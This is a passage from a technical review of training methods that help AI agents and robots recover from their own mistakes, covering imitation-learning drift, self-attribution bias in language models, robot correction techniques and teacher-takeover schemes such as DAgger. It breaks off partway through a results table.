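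Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then to search for the right subset. The trainer either asks an expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or tries the subsets out and compares the rewards. The expert version needed far fewer queries than DAgger. *Fighting Copycat Agents* uses only recorded demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues prove that preventing latching in general requires interaction with the environment, so they doubt that such offline methods can offer strong guarantees.

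### What is known about language models

Language models process their own words in the same form as everyone else's, so the argument should apply to them. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that cannot identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The text now names Maxwell as the author, and people who write such sentences usually know who the author is, so the model treats its guess as a fact. Douglas and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and leave tests on full-scale language models to future work.

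Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. In the second round, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They also gave it advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed, disagreed or contained no answer, and then asked for a final answer.

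Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the answer hidden and no advice, its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly. The visible answer gave it no new information about the question, so its confidence should not have changed. A model that mistakes its own guess for evidence would behave this way.

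A model might also copy its earlier answer without reconsidering the question. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the displayed answer in 74.5% of trials when it had been replaced, compared with 8.8% when it was the model's own. So the model did reconsider the question, and its earlier answer mattered most when the model was unsure.

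The experiment does not show what causes the bias, which could also come from training chat models to sound consistent. General resistance to advice does not fully explain it, because when Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep a visible answer. But o1-preview reasons before it answers, so its earlier answer may sum up work it can no longer see and would then deserve some weight.

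*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a related tendency across ten frontier models, which often rated the same action more favourably when it appeared as their own.

Small models also show something like latching. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma 2 models a bandit with ten arms and a history of random pulls, then repeated one of the pulls up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, though it settled too early on the best arm it had tried. They suggest that the small model's tendency comes from supervised training, and they used reinforcement learning to counter such failures. This increased exploration, but training on bandits does not always prevent early commitment. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that trained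 7-billion-parameter models chose better overall than the untrained model, yet more often permanently stopped choosing the best arm.

None of these experiments controlled what the people or models that produced the training data knew. They show that language models give their own past choices too much weight, as self-delusion predicts, but they don't show that hidden knowledge in the training data is the cause. Self-conditioning is a separate effect and could occur even if the expert had no hidden knowledge.

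### Deleting a false belief from an agent's memory

Many agents now keep notes between sessions, so a wrong conclusion can outlast the run that produced it. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) let 13 copies of an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 explore a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. Every hour, the researchers cleared each agent's context and reset the island, but kept the agent's memory files. Afterwards, each agent had an hour for each of four goals, such as building the tallest tower.

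The experienced agents generally did better than agents with empty memories, but two of them built towers of only four blocks, shorter than any built by an inexperienced agent. In the notes of one weak builder, agent 7, the researchers found the false claim that the "place" command could not stack blocks reliably and that the agent should throw them instead.

Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the belief and compared the edited agent with an intact copy over five one-hour runs per goal. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Deleting notes was not helpful in itself, since removing a correct technique for making extra blocks from another agent's memory reduced the average number of towers it built from six to two.

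This is good evidence that the written belief was holding agent 7 back, because the two copies differed only in their notes. But the test covered only one belief in one agent, and the researchers chose that agent because it performed badly. The belief also does not exactly fit Ortega's argument, because the notes recorded the agent's own conclusions about the island, not a guess that it mistook for an expert's choice. But in both cases, the agent relies on something it produced earlier without checking it again.

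The repair was also unusually easy on the island. Every run started in a fresh world, so no damage remained once the note was gone. If an agent's mistake has changed files or accounts, deleting its record of the mistake can make things worse, as an earlier section described.

Agents rarely deleted their own notes, but they could overturn them. One agent had recorded as fact that it could not place a rock. It later tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the highest point on the island. It recovered because it retested the belief, which an agent that trusts its notes has little reason to do.

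### A teacher that sees more than the student

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who knows the hidden fact, and such an expert can fail to teach the student to look for it. Suppose the student in the box example could look under a lid before choosing, for a small penalty. The expert already knows where the prize is, so it never looks. A student that imitates the expert's answers therefore learns to guess without looking, and wins half the time when it could have won every time.

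*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews training with such "privileged information" and takes from robotics the rule that the extra information is safe if the student can work it out from what it will see in use, and harmful if it can't. A driving program that knows the exact position of every car can teach one that has only a camera, because the camera also shows the cars. But a teacher that knows about the renamed account in the chat run never has to check the account, so it would tell the student to change the name back at once, when the student first needs to learn to check.

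In language-model training, the teacher is often a copy of the student that can also see the correct solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had both continue from failed attempts by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The teacher reached the right answer in 77% of cases and the student in 37%. When the teacher was shown an unrelated solution instead, its success rate fell to 32%, so its advantage came entirely from information that the student lacked. The student can at best match the teacher's average behaviour over all the solutions consistent with what the student sees.

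That average can be useless to the student. *PAST* (2026) describes a task in which the student must write a string of identical bits, all 0s or all 1s, but initially chooses each bit at random. The teacher is told the last bit of the student's attempt and writes that bit at every position, so it always succeeds. From the student's side, the teacher's choice at each position is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just like the student's own choices. The student therefore learns nothing, and for ten bits it still succeeds about 0.2% of the time.

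A teacher that can see the answer can also train away habits that recovery depends on. According to Robert and Qader, such a teacher has little need for words like "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns to use them less. In one study they review, the performance of reasoning models fell by up to 17%, although the same information helped models without reasoning training. This may hurt recovery, because adding "Wait" made the models in Tsui's tests correct many more of their own errors.

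The kind of information the teacher sees also matters. Robert and Qader report another comparison, in which students scored 59.5 on an exam benchmark when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra and 71.3 when it saw hints for each step. Their review mainly covers mathematics, not agents, but agent trainers use the same approach. In *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026), the teacher of a phone-operating agent also sees the screen that follows the correct action. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) notes that this method uses the teacher's corrections only when the student fails and the teacher finds the right action. This limits how often the student copies a better-informed teacher, but the student may still have been unable to find the correction from its own screen. Demonstrations that a model writes using hints carry the same risk if the trainer later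 removes the hints.

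## How do roboticists teach a policy to recover?

Robots, like language agents, get little practice at recovery if they learn only from good demonstrations. Roboticists have worked on this problem since at least 1990, and their methods differ mainly in who causes the mistakes and who corrects them.

### Calculating the correction

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted van at up to 20 miles per hour. It learned by watching a person drive for about five minutes. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, pointed out that the person would keep to the middle of the road, so the network would never learn to return there after drifting.

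Pomerleau's software therefore shifted and rotated each camera image to produce 14 more, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to either side or turned by up to 6 degrees. For each new image, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for.

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, applied the same idea to a larger network and about 72 hours of driving. Two extra cameras behind the windscreen recorded off-centre views, and software simulated other off-centre views by treating the ground as flat. The steering label for each shifted view would bring the car back into position within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns.

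These corrections take almost no work to produce, because the steering needed to return to the middle of the lane can be calculated from the car's distance from it. Neither study tested a network without the shifted views, so it is unclear how much those views helped. The closest equivalent for language agents is to plant a single mistake in a trajectory and follow it immediately with the correction, as in one of the datasets that Hu and colleagues reviewed.

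### Disturbing the demonstrator

Most robot tasks have no formula for the correction. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) had people demonstrate a task while software added random noise to their commands. The people had to correct for the noise to finish the task, and the robot learned from the commands they intended.

The noise should resemble the errors the trained robot will make, but nobody knows those errors before training. DART estimates them by training a first policy on a few demonstrations and measuring how its commands differ from the person's. It then generates noise with the same pattern, and the trainer can scale up the noise if the final robot is likely to make larger errors.

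In one experiment, four people taught a robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions (no noise, noise, and a higher level of noise). The robot succeeded 49% of the time when the later demonstrations had no noise and 79% when they included it. The higher level gave 72%, perhaps because it made the task too hard for the people. The method assumes that noise does not change how people demonstrate, which may not be true.

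Adding noise to the demonstrator's actions is also safer than letting an unfinished policy act, as DAgger does. When Laskey and colleagues collected data for a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the demonstrator.

Noise produces only small slips close to the right path. This suits robots because small errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially, as Simchowitz and colleagues showed. But random changes to a language agent's commands would mostly produce typing errors, and would rarely give the agent a plausible false premise.

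### Letting a person take over

DAgger collects corrections for the policy's real mistakes, but it is awkward for human experts. A driver has to turn a steering wheel that may have no effect on the car, and people steer badly without feedback. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the policy drive until the driver judges that the car is in danger. The driver then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the stretches under human control become new training data.

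Kelly and colleagues compared three training methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. The policy trained by behaviour cloning left the road six times and collided once. The DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They acknowledge that the test was too small for firm conclusions.

The researchers also used the takeovers to estimate risk. The policy consisted of several networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks' outputs disagreed whenever the person took control. They used the average disagreement at the later takeovers as a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it. Disagreement signals that a situation is unfamiliar, so it may not reveal a false premise that makes the situation look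 normal.

Kelly and colleagues say their method does not suit tasks where the person can't quickly recognise a dangerous situation and react to it. This seriously limits its use for language agents, whose mistakes can stay hidden for many steps.

### What to do with the mistake in a recovery episode

Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers still train these models mostly on successful demonstrations. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied how to add episodes to the training data in which something goes wrong and the robot recovers.

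Suppose a gripper closes too early, misses a towel, then opens again and picks it up. Behaviour cloning on the whole episode teaches the robot the early closing as well as the correction. RePO-VLA deals with this in two stages. The first cuts off everything before the correction, so the episode starts with the empty gripper and contains only the correction.

Liufu and colleagues leave the mistake out of training partly because the robot should not learn to imitate it. They also say this prevents causal confusion, since a robot trained on whole episodes might learn to treat the mistake as the cue for the correction. That second reason fits their policy less well, because the policy receives only the current observation and has no record of the earlier mistake.

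The second stage brings back the complete episodes and adds a label between 0 and 1 to each moment. Successful demonstrations and corrections get 1, and the actions that led to the mistake get 0. Attempts that failed completely may still contain a good beginning, so their labels start higher and fall quickly:

$$v_t = V\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)^3.$$

A separate model estimates $V$, how close the attempt came to success, by comparing video of the attempt with videos of successful ones. $T$ is the length of the attempt. If $V = 0.8$, the label is 0.8 at the start, about 0.58 a tenth of the way through and 0.1 at the halfway point. The policy learns which actions go with which labels. When the robot is running, the policy always receives the label 1, which steers it towards the actions that made progress, and it needs no separate system to detect mistakes.

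Liufu and colleagues compared several versions on a task where two robot arms fold a towel. In the disturbed condition, a person interfered once per trial, for example by moving the towel.

| Training data | Success without disturbance | Success with disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| With complete recovery episodes added | 0% | Not tested |
| With only the corrections added | 40% | 20% |
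| With four times the recovery data, no labels | 20% | 20% |
| Same data, with another method's progress estimates | 50% | 20% |
| Same data, with RePO-VLA's labels | 70% | 70% |

Adding complete recovery episodes made the robot fail every time. Cutting out the mistakes prevented this harm but did not improve performance on this task. With four times the recovery data, the labels made a large difference, so the gain did not come from the extra data alone. But each figure comes from only ten trials, so one trial changes it by 10 percentage points.

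Across all four real-world tasks, corrections alone raised average success under disturbance from 20% to 37.5%. Adding the second stage with the original amount of recovery data gave only 30%, which Liufu and colleagues attribute to having too few examples of failure and recovery. The larger improvement they highlight, from 20% to 75%, covers only two of the tasks and requires four times the recovery data.

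Liufu and colleagues also tested ten simulated tasks in which the gripper stayed open for about a second just as the robot tried to grasp something. Average success rose from about 15% to between 37% and 43%, depending on how much the scenes varied. These disturbances resemble the ones in the training data, and they do not claim that the robot can recover from new kinds of failure.

### Learning from corrections and practice

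A robot's own attempts are a plentiful source of data, but they contain mistakes. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) combined these attempts with demonstrations and with corrections from people who took over by remote control. Physical Intelligence explains in its account of the work that a policy trained only to copy its past behaviour would keep making the same mistakes.

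The RECAP method uses a value function to estimate how well an attempt is going. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the value function predicted. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled with its advantage, and in use it receives a signal to choose good ones. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the robot collects experience in batches and the policy changes only between batches, so the developers can test each new version before continuing.

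On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of the human corrections. Physical Intelligence released a newer model, $\pi_{0.7}$, in April 2026.

RECAP and RePO-VLA both let a policy learn from mistakes without imitating them. Liufu and colleagues compared the two on pouring water and folding towels, with the same amount of recovery data. Under disturbance, RePO-VLA succeeded in 65% of trials and RECAP in 60%. Without disturbance, RECAP succeeded in 75% and RePO-VLA in 70%. These differences are too small to show that either method is better, and the comparison used a reproduction of RECAP that left out its repeated rounds of practice.

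### A separate policy for recovery

In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to do the task and another to restore the scene after a failure. For example, if a ring catches on the tip of a peg, the recovery policy receives the instruction to push the ring down, and then the task policy resumes.

When a real robot explores failures, someone has to keep resetting the scene, and objects can break. Recova therefore begins in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot's workstation that a coding agent builds from recordings. The agent attempts the task there and writes a program to correct each failure it encounters. The successful attempts and corrections become the first training data for the two policies.

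On the real robot, the process works like this:

1. A vision-language model watches the task policy and decides when to intervene.
2. If the scene needs restoring, it gives the recovery policy an instruction.
3. It checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt.
4. If the recovery fails, or the recovery policy has not learned a suitable skill, a person demonstrates what to do.
5. Successful attempts and human demonstrations become training data for whichever policy they can help. The system keeps failed segments for analysis but does not train on them.

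The robot attempted four tasks, including stacking rings and packing a pencil box, 20 times each. The initial task policy succeeded in 23.8% of trials. Further training on the collected data raised this to 77.5%, and adding the recovery policy raised it to 87.5%. Most of the improvement came from a better task policy, while the recovery policy added 8 successes in 80 trials. It helped most with the rings and the pencil box, where one misplaced object can block the remaining steps.

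On one of the tasks, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of the seven episodes in the fourth. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and comes from a single task.

Recova also uses a separate model to detect the problem and check the repair, while the recovery policy learns only to repair the scene. The results therefore don't show that a policy can learn to detect its own mistakes.

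### Practising from saved mistakes

In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach recovery, starting some training attempts just after a mistake. They generated simulated tasks that included a deliberate error, saved the complete state of the scene after the error, and had the model continue from there.

Their model has 2 billion parameters and chooses between four high-level actions: picking something up, putting it down, moving the arm back to its resting position and declaring the task finished. After each action, a program checks the scene. For picking up and putting down, the main part of the reward is

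$$q(s_{t+1}) - q(s_t), \qquad q = \text{progress} - \text{penalty}.$$

Putting a piece of fruit on the wrong tray increases the penalty, which lowers the reward for that action. Taking it off again earns a positive reward.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of errors the model corrected in held-out tasks from 42.5% to 65.5%. When the researchers left out the saved mistakes, the rate was only 39.1%, so ordinary practice did not improve recovery. When they used the same type of algorithm but rewarded whole attempts instead of individual actions, the rate was only 47.1%.

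About 70% of the improvement came from one kind of error, in which the robot's arm blocked the camera. The correction is to move the arm away, and the model's success rate at this rose from 40.7% to 89.2%. For misplaced objects, which are closer to the mistakes in the chat run, the success rate rose from 27.0% to 40.1%. Without further training, the model also moved a real robot's arm away in 78.7% of cases where the arm blocked the camera, compared with none before reinforcement learning.

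Correcting the error was often not enough to finish the task properly. After a mistake, the trained model corrected it and finished the task without further errors only 22.2% of the time, up from 8.6%. The much larger Qwen3.8-Max did best of all the models tested, at 26.6%.

### When correcting drift is not enough

Many robot policies predict a sequence of movements and carry out several of them before looking at the scene again. A common explanation for why this helps is that the robot makes fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation.

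The policies saw only the two most recent camera frames. Those trained on human demonstrations worked best when they carried out several movements before looking again, while those trained on demonstrations from a program that chose its actions from the same two frames worked best when they looked after every movement. People also rely on memory, such as how long they have been waiting or how many times they have tried to line up a part. A policy can't tell these things from two frames, so it may repeat the same movement indefinitely. Committing to a longer sequence helps it get past that point.

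The researchers then used HG-DAgger to reduce compounding error directly. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, they found the point where each failed attempt needed help, reset the simulation to that point and collected a correction. They did this for three rounds of 40 corrections. The starting policies were trained on 200 demonstrations by scripted experts with or without memory.

The corrections produced no noticeable shift in favor of short sequences for policies that learned from the expert with memory, and only a slight one for the others. This suggests that compounding error is not the main reason for executing long sequences, because if it were, the corrections should have made short sequences work much better. The corrections fixed basic failures, such as missing the hole when inserting a table leg, but the robot still got stuck repeating its alignment movements because the expert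 giving the corrections also relied on memory that the policy lacked.

Compounding error mattered when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that learned from the memoryless expert did best when it carried out four movements at a time. Zeng and colleagues suggest that scarce data may explain why an earlier study reached a different conclusion. Their HG-DAgger test covers a single simulated task, so its result may not hold for robots in general.

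Policies with a longer history did better. With 1,000 demonstrations by the expert with memory, the best policies saw 12 to 20 frames, made fewer than four movements between observations and succeeded 93.2% of the time. The best policy with two frames made six movements between observations and succeeded 90.6% of the time. Earlier studies found that a longer history can make a policy copy its own past actions, but here the history also contained information about what the expert was doing, and a correction can only teach a policy to respond to something it can observe.

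### What carries over to language agents

Starting from saved mistakes is easier for language agents than for robots. A robotics lab needs either a person to put the objects back or a simulator that behaves like the real world. A language agent's developer can often copy a virtual computer or replay recorded actions, as Hu and colleagues did in their takeover tests, and start many attempts from the same mistake. These methods can't reset anything outside the copy, such as a message sent to a real colleague, so training environments use simulated people and services.

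Expert corrections are harder to get for language agents than for self-driving cars. A driver can show the right correction in seconds by turning the wheel. An expert who takes over from a language agent may have to read dozens of steps, work out which belief was wrong and find everything the agent changed because of it. A stronger language model can supply corrections more cheaply than a person, but it may also miss the mistake.

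Human takeover also depends on the supervisor spotting the problem. A car drifting off the road is easy to see, but a supervisor watching the chat run would have seen only an agent waiting for a reply. By the time anyone took over, the agent might have wasted many turns. The demonstration would then show how to repair the damage, but not how to suspect the false premise sooner.

RePO-VLA's approach is also less useful when errors are hidden. It can work without an error detector because the camera shows the empty gripper or the displaced towel. Even the robot with its arm in front of the camera could see that something was in the way. An agent gets no such sign when a number in a spreadsheet is wrong.

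Robots and software agents also cause different kinds of damage. A robot can break an object beyond repair, while a developer can restore a deleted file from a backup. But physical damage usually stays in one place, while a wrong number can spread to other files, messages and people's decisions, and the agent then has to correct every copy that matters.

A trainer can throw away more of a failed attempt when recovery doesn't depend on what happened earlier. A robot can pick up a towel if it knows where the towel is now, but to repair the renamed account in the chat run, the agent needs to know which account it changed and what the old name was. Cutting the mistake out of the training example could remove this information. Training the agent to imitate every step, however, would also teach it the mistake, which may be what happened to the towel-folding robot that failed every time. A trainer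 can instead keep the mistake in the language agent's history and train the model only on the actions that follow it.

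## Does it help to let a teacher take over from the student's own states?

A trainer who keeps a mistake in the agent's history and trains only on what follows needs a source of good actions from that point on. Several groups have used a stronger language model for this. Students trained this way usually complete a few percent more tasks than students that learn only from the teacher's full runs. It is less clear that they recover better from mistakes, because most of the studies measured only task success.

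### Switching once, at a random turn

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, trained agents to fix bugs in software projects. An on-policy expert correction is a run that the student starts and the teacher finishes:

1. The researchers' software draws a random turn between 0 and 30, and the student starts the task.
2. At that turn the teacher takes over. It receives the history in its own format, and nothing tells it that another model wrote the earlier steps.
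3. The teacher continues until it submits a fix or runs out of turns. If the student submits before the switch, the researchers discard the run.
4. They keep a run only if the final code passes all the tests for that bug.
5. The student trains on the runs that remain. It sees the whole history, but the loss covers only the teacher's turns.

In DAgger, the teacher gives one action for each state. Letting the teacher finish the run instead loses DAgger's formal guarantee, but it makes the fourth step possible, because tests only work on finished runs.

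In one training run, the student had to fix a configuration file checker that rejected a list of files to ignore. The student spent 29 turns rereading the same three source files. The teacher read the rest of the file the student had open, found the code that accepted only a single string, and fixed it. This was an easy recovery because the student hadn't changed anything, so the teacher had no bad edits to undo.

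The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks. The larger student, a 32-billion-parameter model, solved 31.2% of them after training on 2,000 runs by its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training on 3,000 more complete teacher runs raised this to 36.0%. With about the same number of examples, 2,000 complete runs and 961 corrections, it rose to 40.0%. Lauffer and colleagues report relative gains over plain imitation of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for the larger one. The 13% matches a comparison with about 2,000 examples on each side, in which the student trained with corrections solved 23 more tasks.

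The closest competing model, SWE-smith-LM-32B, has the same base model and was trained on about 5,000 complete runs by the same teacher. Its developers published a score of 40.2%, slightly above the 40.0% of the student with corrections. It scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues ran it in their own set-up, which is the fairer comparison because both models then ran under the same conditions. But the gap between its two scores is about as large as the gain from the corrections.

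### Repetitive runs do harm

Small models often get stuck in loops, and the tests don't remove looping runs that still succeed, as sometimes happens on easy tasks. Lauffer and colleagues also dropped any run in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. This removed 8.5% of the smaller student's runs and 3.6% of the larger one's.

Leaving those few runs in lowered the larger student's score from 40.0% to 36.4%. The smaller student, tested on a different set of tasks, fell from 17% to 11%, below its 13.3% before the training. Imitating the student's turns as well as the teacher's made no difference to the smaller student, but lowered the larger one's score to 31.8%, almost back to where it started.

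The way the researchers chose the turn at which the teacher takes over may have made loops more common in the data. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) points out that drawing this turn from a fixed range favours long student runs. A student that finishes in 10 turns reaches the switch only about a third of the time, while one still looping after 30 turns always does. The paper's own method picks the turn from the student's finished run, so every run counts equally.

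### Mixing teacher and student turn by turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger algorithm. At each turn, the teacher acts with probability $\beta$ and the student otherwise. The teacher labels every turn with the action it would have taken, whoever acts, and the student trains on all of these labels. The student therefore learns what to do at the turn where it went wrong as well as at the turns that follow. In a second version, the student starts and the teacher finishes, but the teacher still labels every turn.

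The teacher's share falls over five rounds of data collection:

$$\beta_i = \max\left(0.6,\; 1.0 - 0.2\,(i-1)\right).$$

The teacher takes every turn in the first round, an average of 80% in the second, and 60% in each of the last three. At 60%, the student has only about a 1% chance of taking any given five turns in a row. The data therefore contain many small deviations but hardly any long stretches in which the student builds on its own mistake.

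Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. They report SWE-bench Verified scores for the 466 tasks that would run on their system.

| Training | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Plain imitation | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
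| Teacher and student mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points with one student and 3.6 with the other, or about 18 and 17 of the 466 tasks. With that many tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither lead is conclusive by itself, but mixing led with both students and the order was the same on a separate set of 100 tasks. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weak, because that method used only 293 training tasks while the others drew on 2,338.

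Switching once did worse than mixing for both students. Li and colleagues kept every run that ended in a valid submission, whether or not it passed the tests, so this comparison doesn't directly evaluate the recipe by Lauffer and colleagues.

### Measuring covariate shift in agents

Both groups also measured how far students drift from their teachers. Lauffer and colleagues gave 10 tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to two students that had learned to imitate it, and ran each model 50 times. A separate model turned the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories got similar numbers. The researchers then compared the student's histories with the teacher's using the Fréchet distance,

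$$\lVert\mu_S-\mu_T\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_T-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of a set of histories and $\Sigma$ describes how they spread around it. The distance is zero if both match.

The distance between the student's and teacher's runs dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. Different samples of the teacher's own runs stayed close together, so chance doesn't explain the rise. But a history includes everything that has happened, even harmless differences in style, so the distance can grow even if the student makes no further mistakes.

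Li and colleagues instead measured how much the student disagreed with the teacher. They let the 4-billion-parameter student act and calculated its reverse KL divergence from the teacher in the situations it reached. With plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to 0.126. With either kind of mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

Training on mixed runs seems to keep the student closer to its teacher when it acts alone. But this result is an average over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the gap still widens from turn to turn. The turn-by-turn curves from Lauffer and colleagues cover only students trained by plain imitation. Neither group tracked a student trained with corrections turn by turn to see whether it drifted away from the teacher and came back.

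### Whose situations, whose answers?

Li and colleagues describe the training methods with one formula. Leaving out an optional term that limits how far the model can change, each method maximises the average of

$$w(s,a)\,\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $s$ is the situation, including the history, $a$ is an action and $w$ is its weight. The methods differ in where these three come from.

| Method | Who reaches the situation | Who supplies the action | Weight |
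|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Teacher | Teacher | Always 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | How much better the result was than expected |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | Log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's |
| DAgger for agents | Teacher and student mixed | Teacher | Always 1 |

The third column matters most for recovery. Reinforcement learning and this form of distillation can reward a repair only if the student tries it. DAgger's teacher can supply a repair the student hasn't tried, but only if it detects that the student acted on a false premise.

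DAgger and on-policy distillation differ in more than one way, so comparing their scores can't show which difference matters. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) varied the loss and the source of the partial answers separately for a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. With the loss held fixed, continuing from the student's partial answers instead of the teacher's raised average accuracy by 1.8 points. The gain was 3.55 points when training covered up to 4,096 tokens per answer, which fits the idea that drift matters more in longer outputs. The student used no tools and changed nothing outside its own text.

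### How long should the teacher stay in control?

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tests teacher takeovers of lengths between a single step and a full continuation, on question answering with a search tool, household tasks in ALFWorld, and command-line tasks.

On the command-line tasks, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 7.8 points higher when the teacher took over for three steps rather than one. One-step corrections left the student's score about where it had been. Three steps also did about as well as letting the teacher finish, and beat the best student trained only on complete demonstrations by 5.4 points, for 83% less spending on the teacher. The uncertainty is large because there were only 70 test tasks. In question answering, two or three steps again beat one, but by only about half a point. On the household tasks, five steps came close to letting the teacher finish, though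 even letting it finish had no clear advantage over more demonstrations.

One step may not be enough to show a recovery. In the chat run, changing the account name back would have been only the first step. A few steps may be enough for most local repairs, but a mistake that has spread through many files could need far more.

The paper also finds no clear benefit from keeping only the teacher's successful continuations. Discarding the teacher's late steps sometimes helped slightly, perhaps because long continuations tend to come from a teacher that is also struggling.

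### Making a teacher out of hints

The teacher does not have to be a stronger model. In *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025), it is the same model with extra instructions from a person. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, first learns to work without its manual of tools and advice. Each later round then corrects its mistakes:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks without hints.
2. People read its failed runs, describe each common kind of mistake and write a hint against it, such as a reminder to print a value before using it.
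3. A language model finds the steps where each mistake occurs.
4. At those steps, the agent sees the hint and chooses again.
5. The agent trains to give the same response without the hint.

After the first round of training, the agent scored 91.8% on ToolQA, which tests looking up data with tools, and 82.8% on OfficeBench, which tests office work. After three rounds, two of which used corrective hints, it scored 97.9% and 90.3%. People wrote only 32 hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench. GPT-4o, with all the instructions in its prompt, scored 92.8% and 89.9%. The agent scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on kinds of ToolQA questions missing from the training data.

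Hints also avoid the problem of a teacher that already knows the facts and so doesn't show the student how to check them. If a hint reminds the agent to check the recipient before waiting for an answer, the agent can still make that check when the hint is removed.

### Better recovery, or fewer mistakes?

A higher score can come from either. Suppose that a share $m$ of runs contains a serious mistake, that the agent recovers in a share $c$ of those, and that it always succeeds otherwise. Its success rate is

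$$1-m(1-c).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of runs contain such a mistake. A success rate of 23.4% then means that the agent recovers 19% of the time. The 4-billion-parameter student reached 27.3% with turn-by-turn mixing, which could mean that it recovered 23% of the time, or that it recovered no more often but made the mistake in only 90% of runs. Every score in this section so far has the same ambiguity.

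Some of the methods seem designed to prevent mistakes. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the teacher correct only the student's earliest error, and their 7-billion-parameter student matched a 72-billion-parameter teacher. The student practises the right action at the point where it went wrong. The hints of Alakuijala and colleagues are given at the same point, so neither method has the agent start from the situation its mistake would have caused.

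The two software studies used a language model to sort failed runs and look for changes in behaviour, but the results are weak evidence about recovery. Among runs that ended without a submission, Lauffer and colleagues found loops in 53.7% for their best student and 50.0% for the student trained on 3,000 additional complete teacher runs. Li and colleagues found that this share fell from 30.5% with plain imitation to 22.7% with turn-by-turn mixing, but only about 2% of their runs ended without a submission, so each percentage is based on around ten runs.

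*LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives much better evidence. Its agent writes a program that tests a chip design in simulation. The simulator reports how much of the design the program exercised, and the agent can revise the program three times. The researchers recorded how many programs passed at each stage, so we can calculate the share of failed first drafts that the agent repaired.

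| Model | First draft passes | Passes after three revisions | Share of failed drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 13.7% | 28.4% | 17% |
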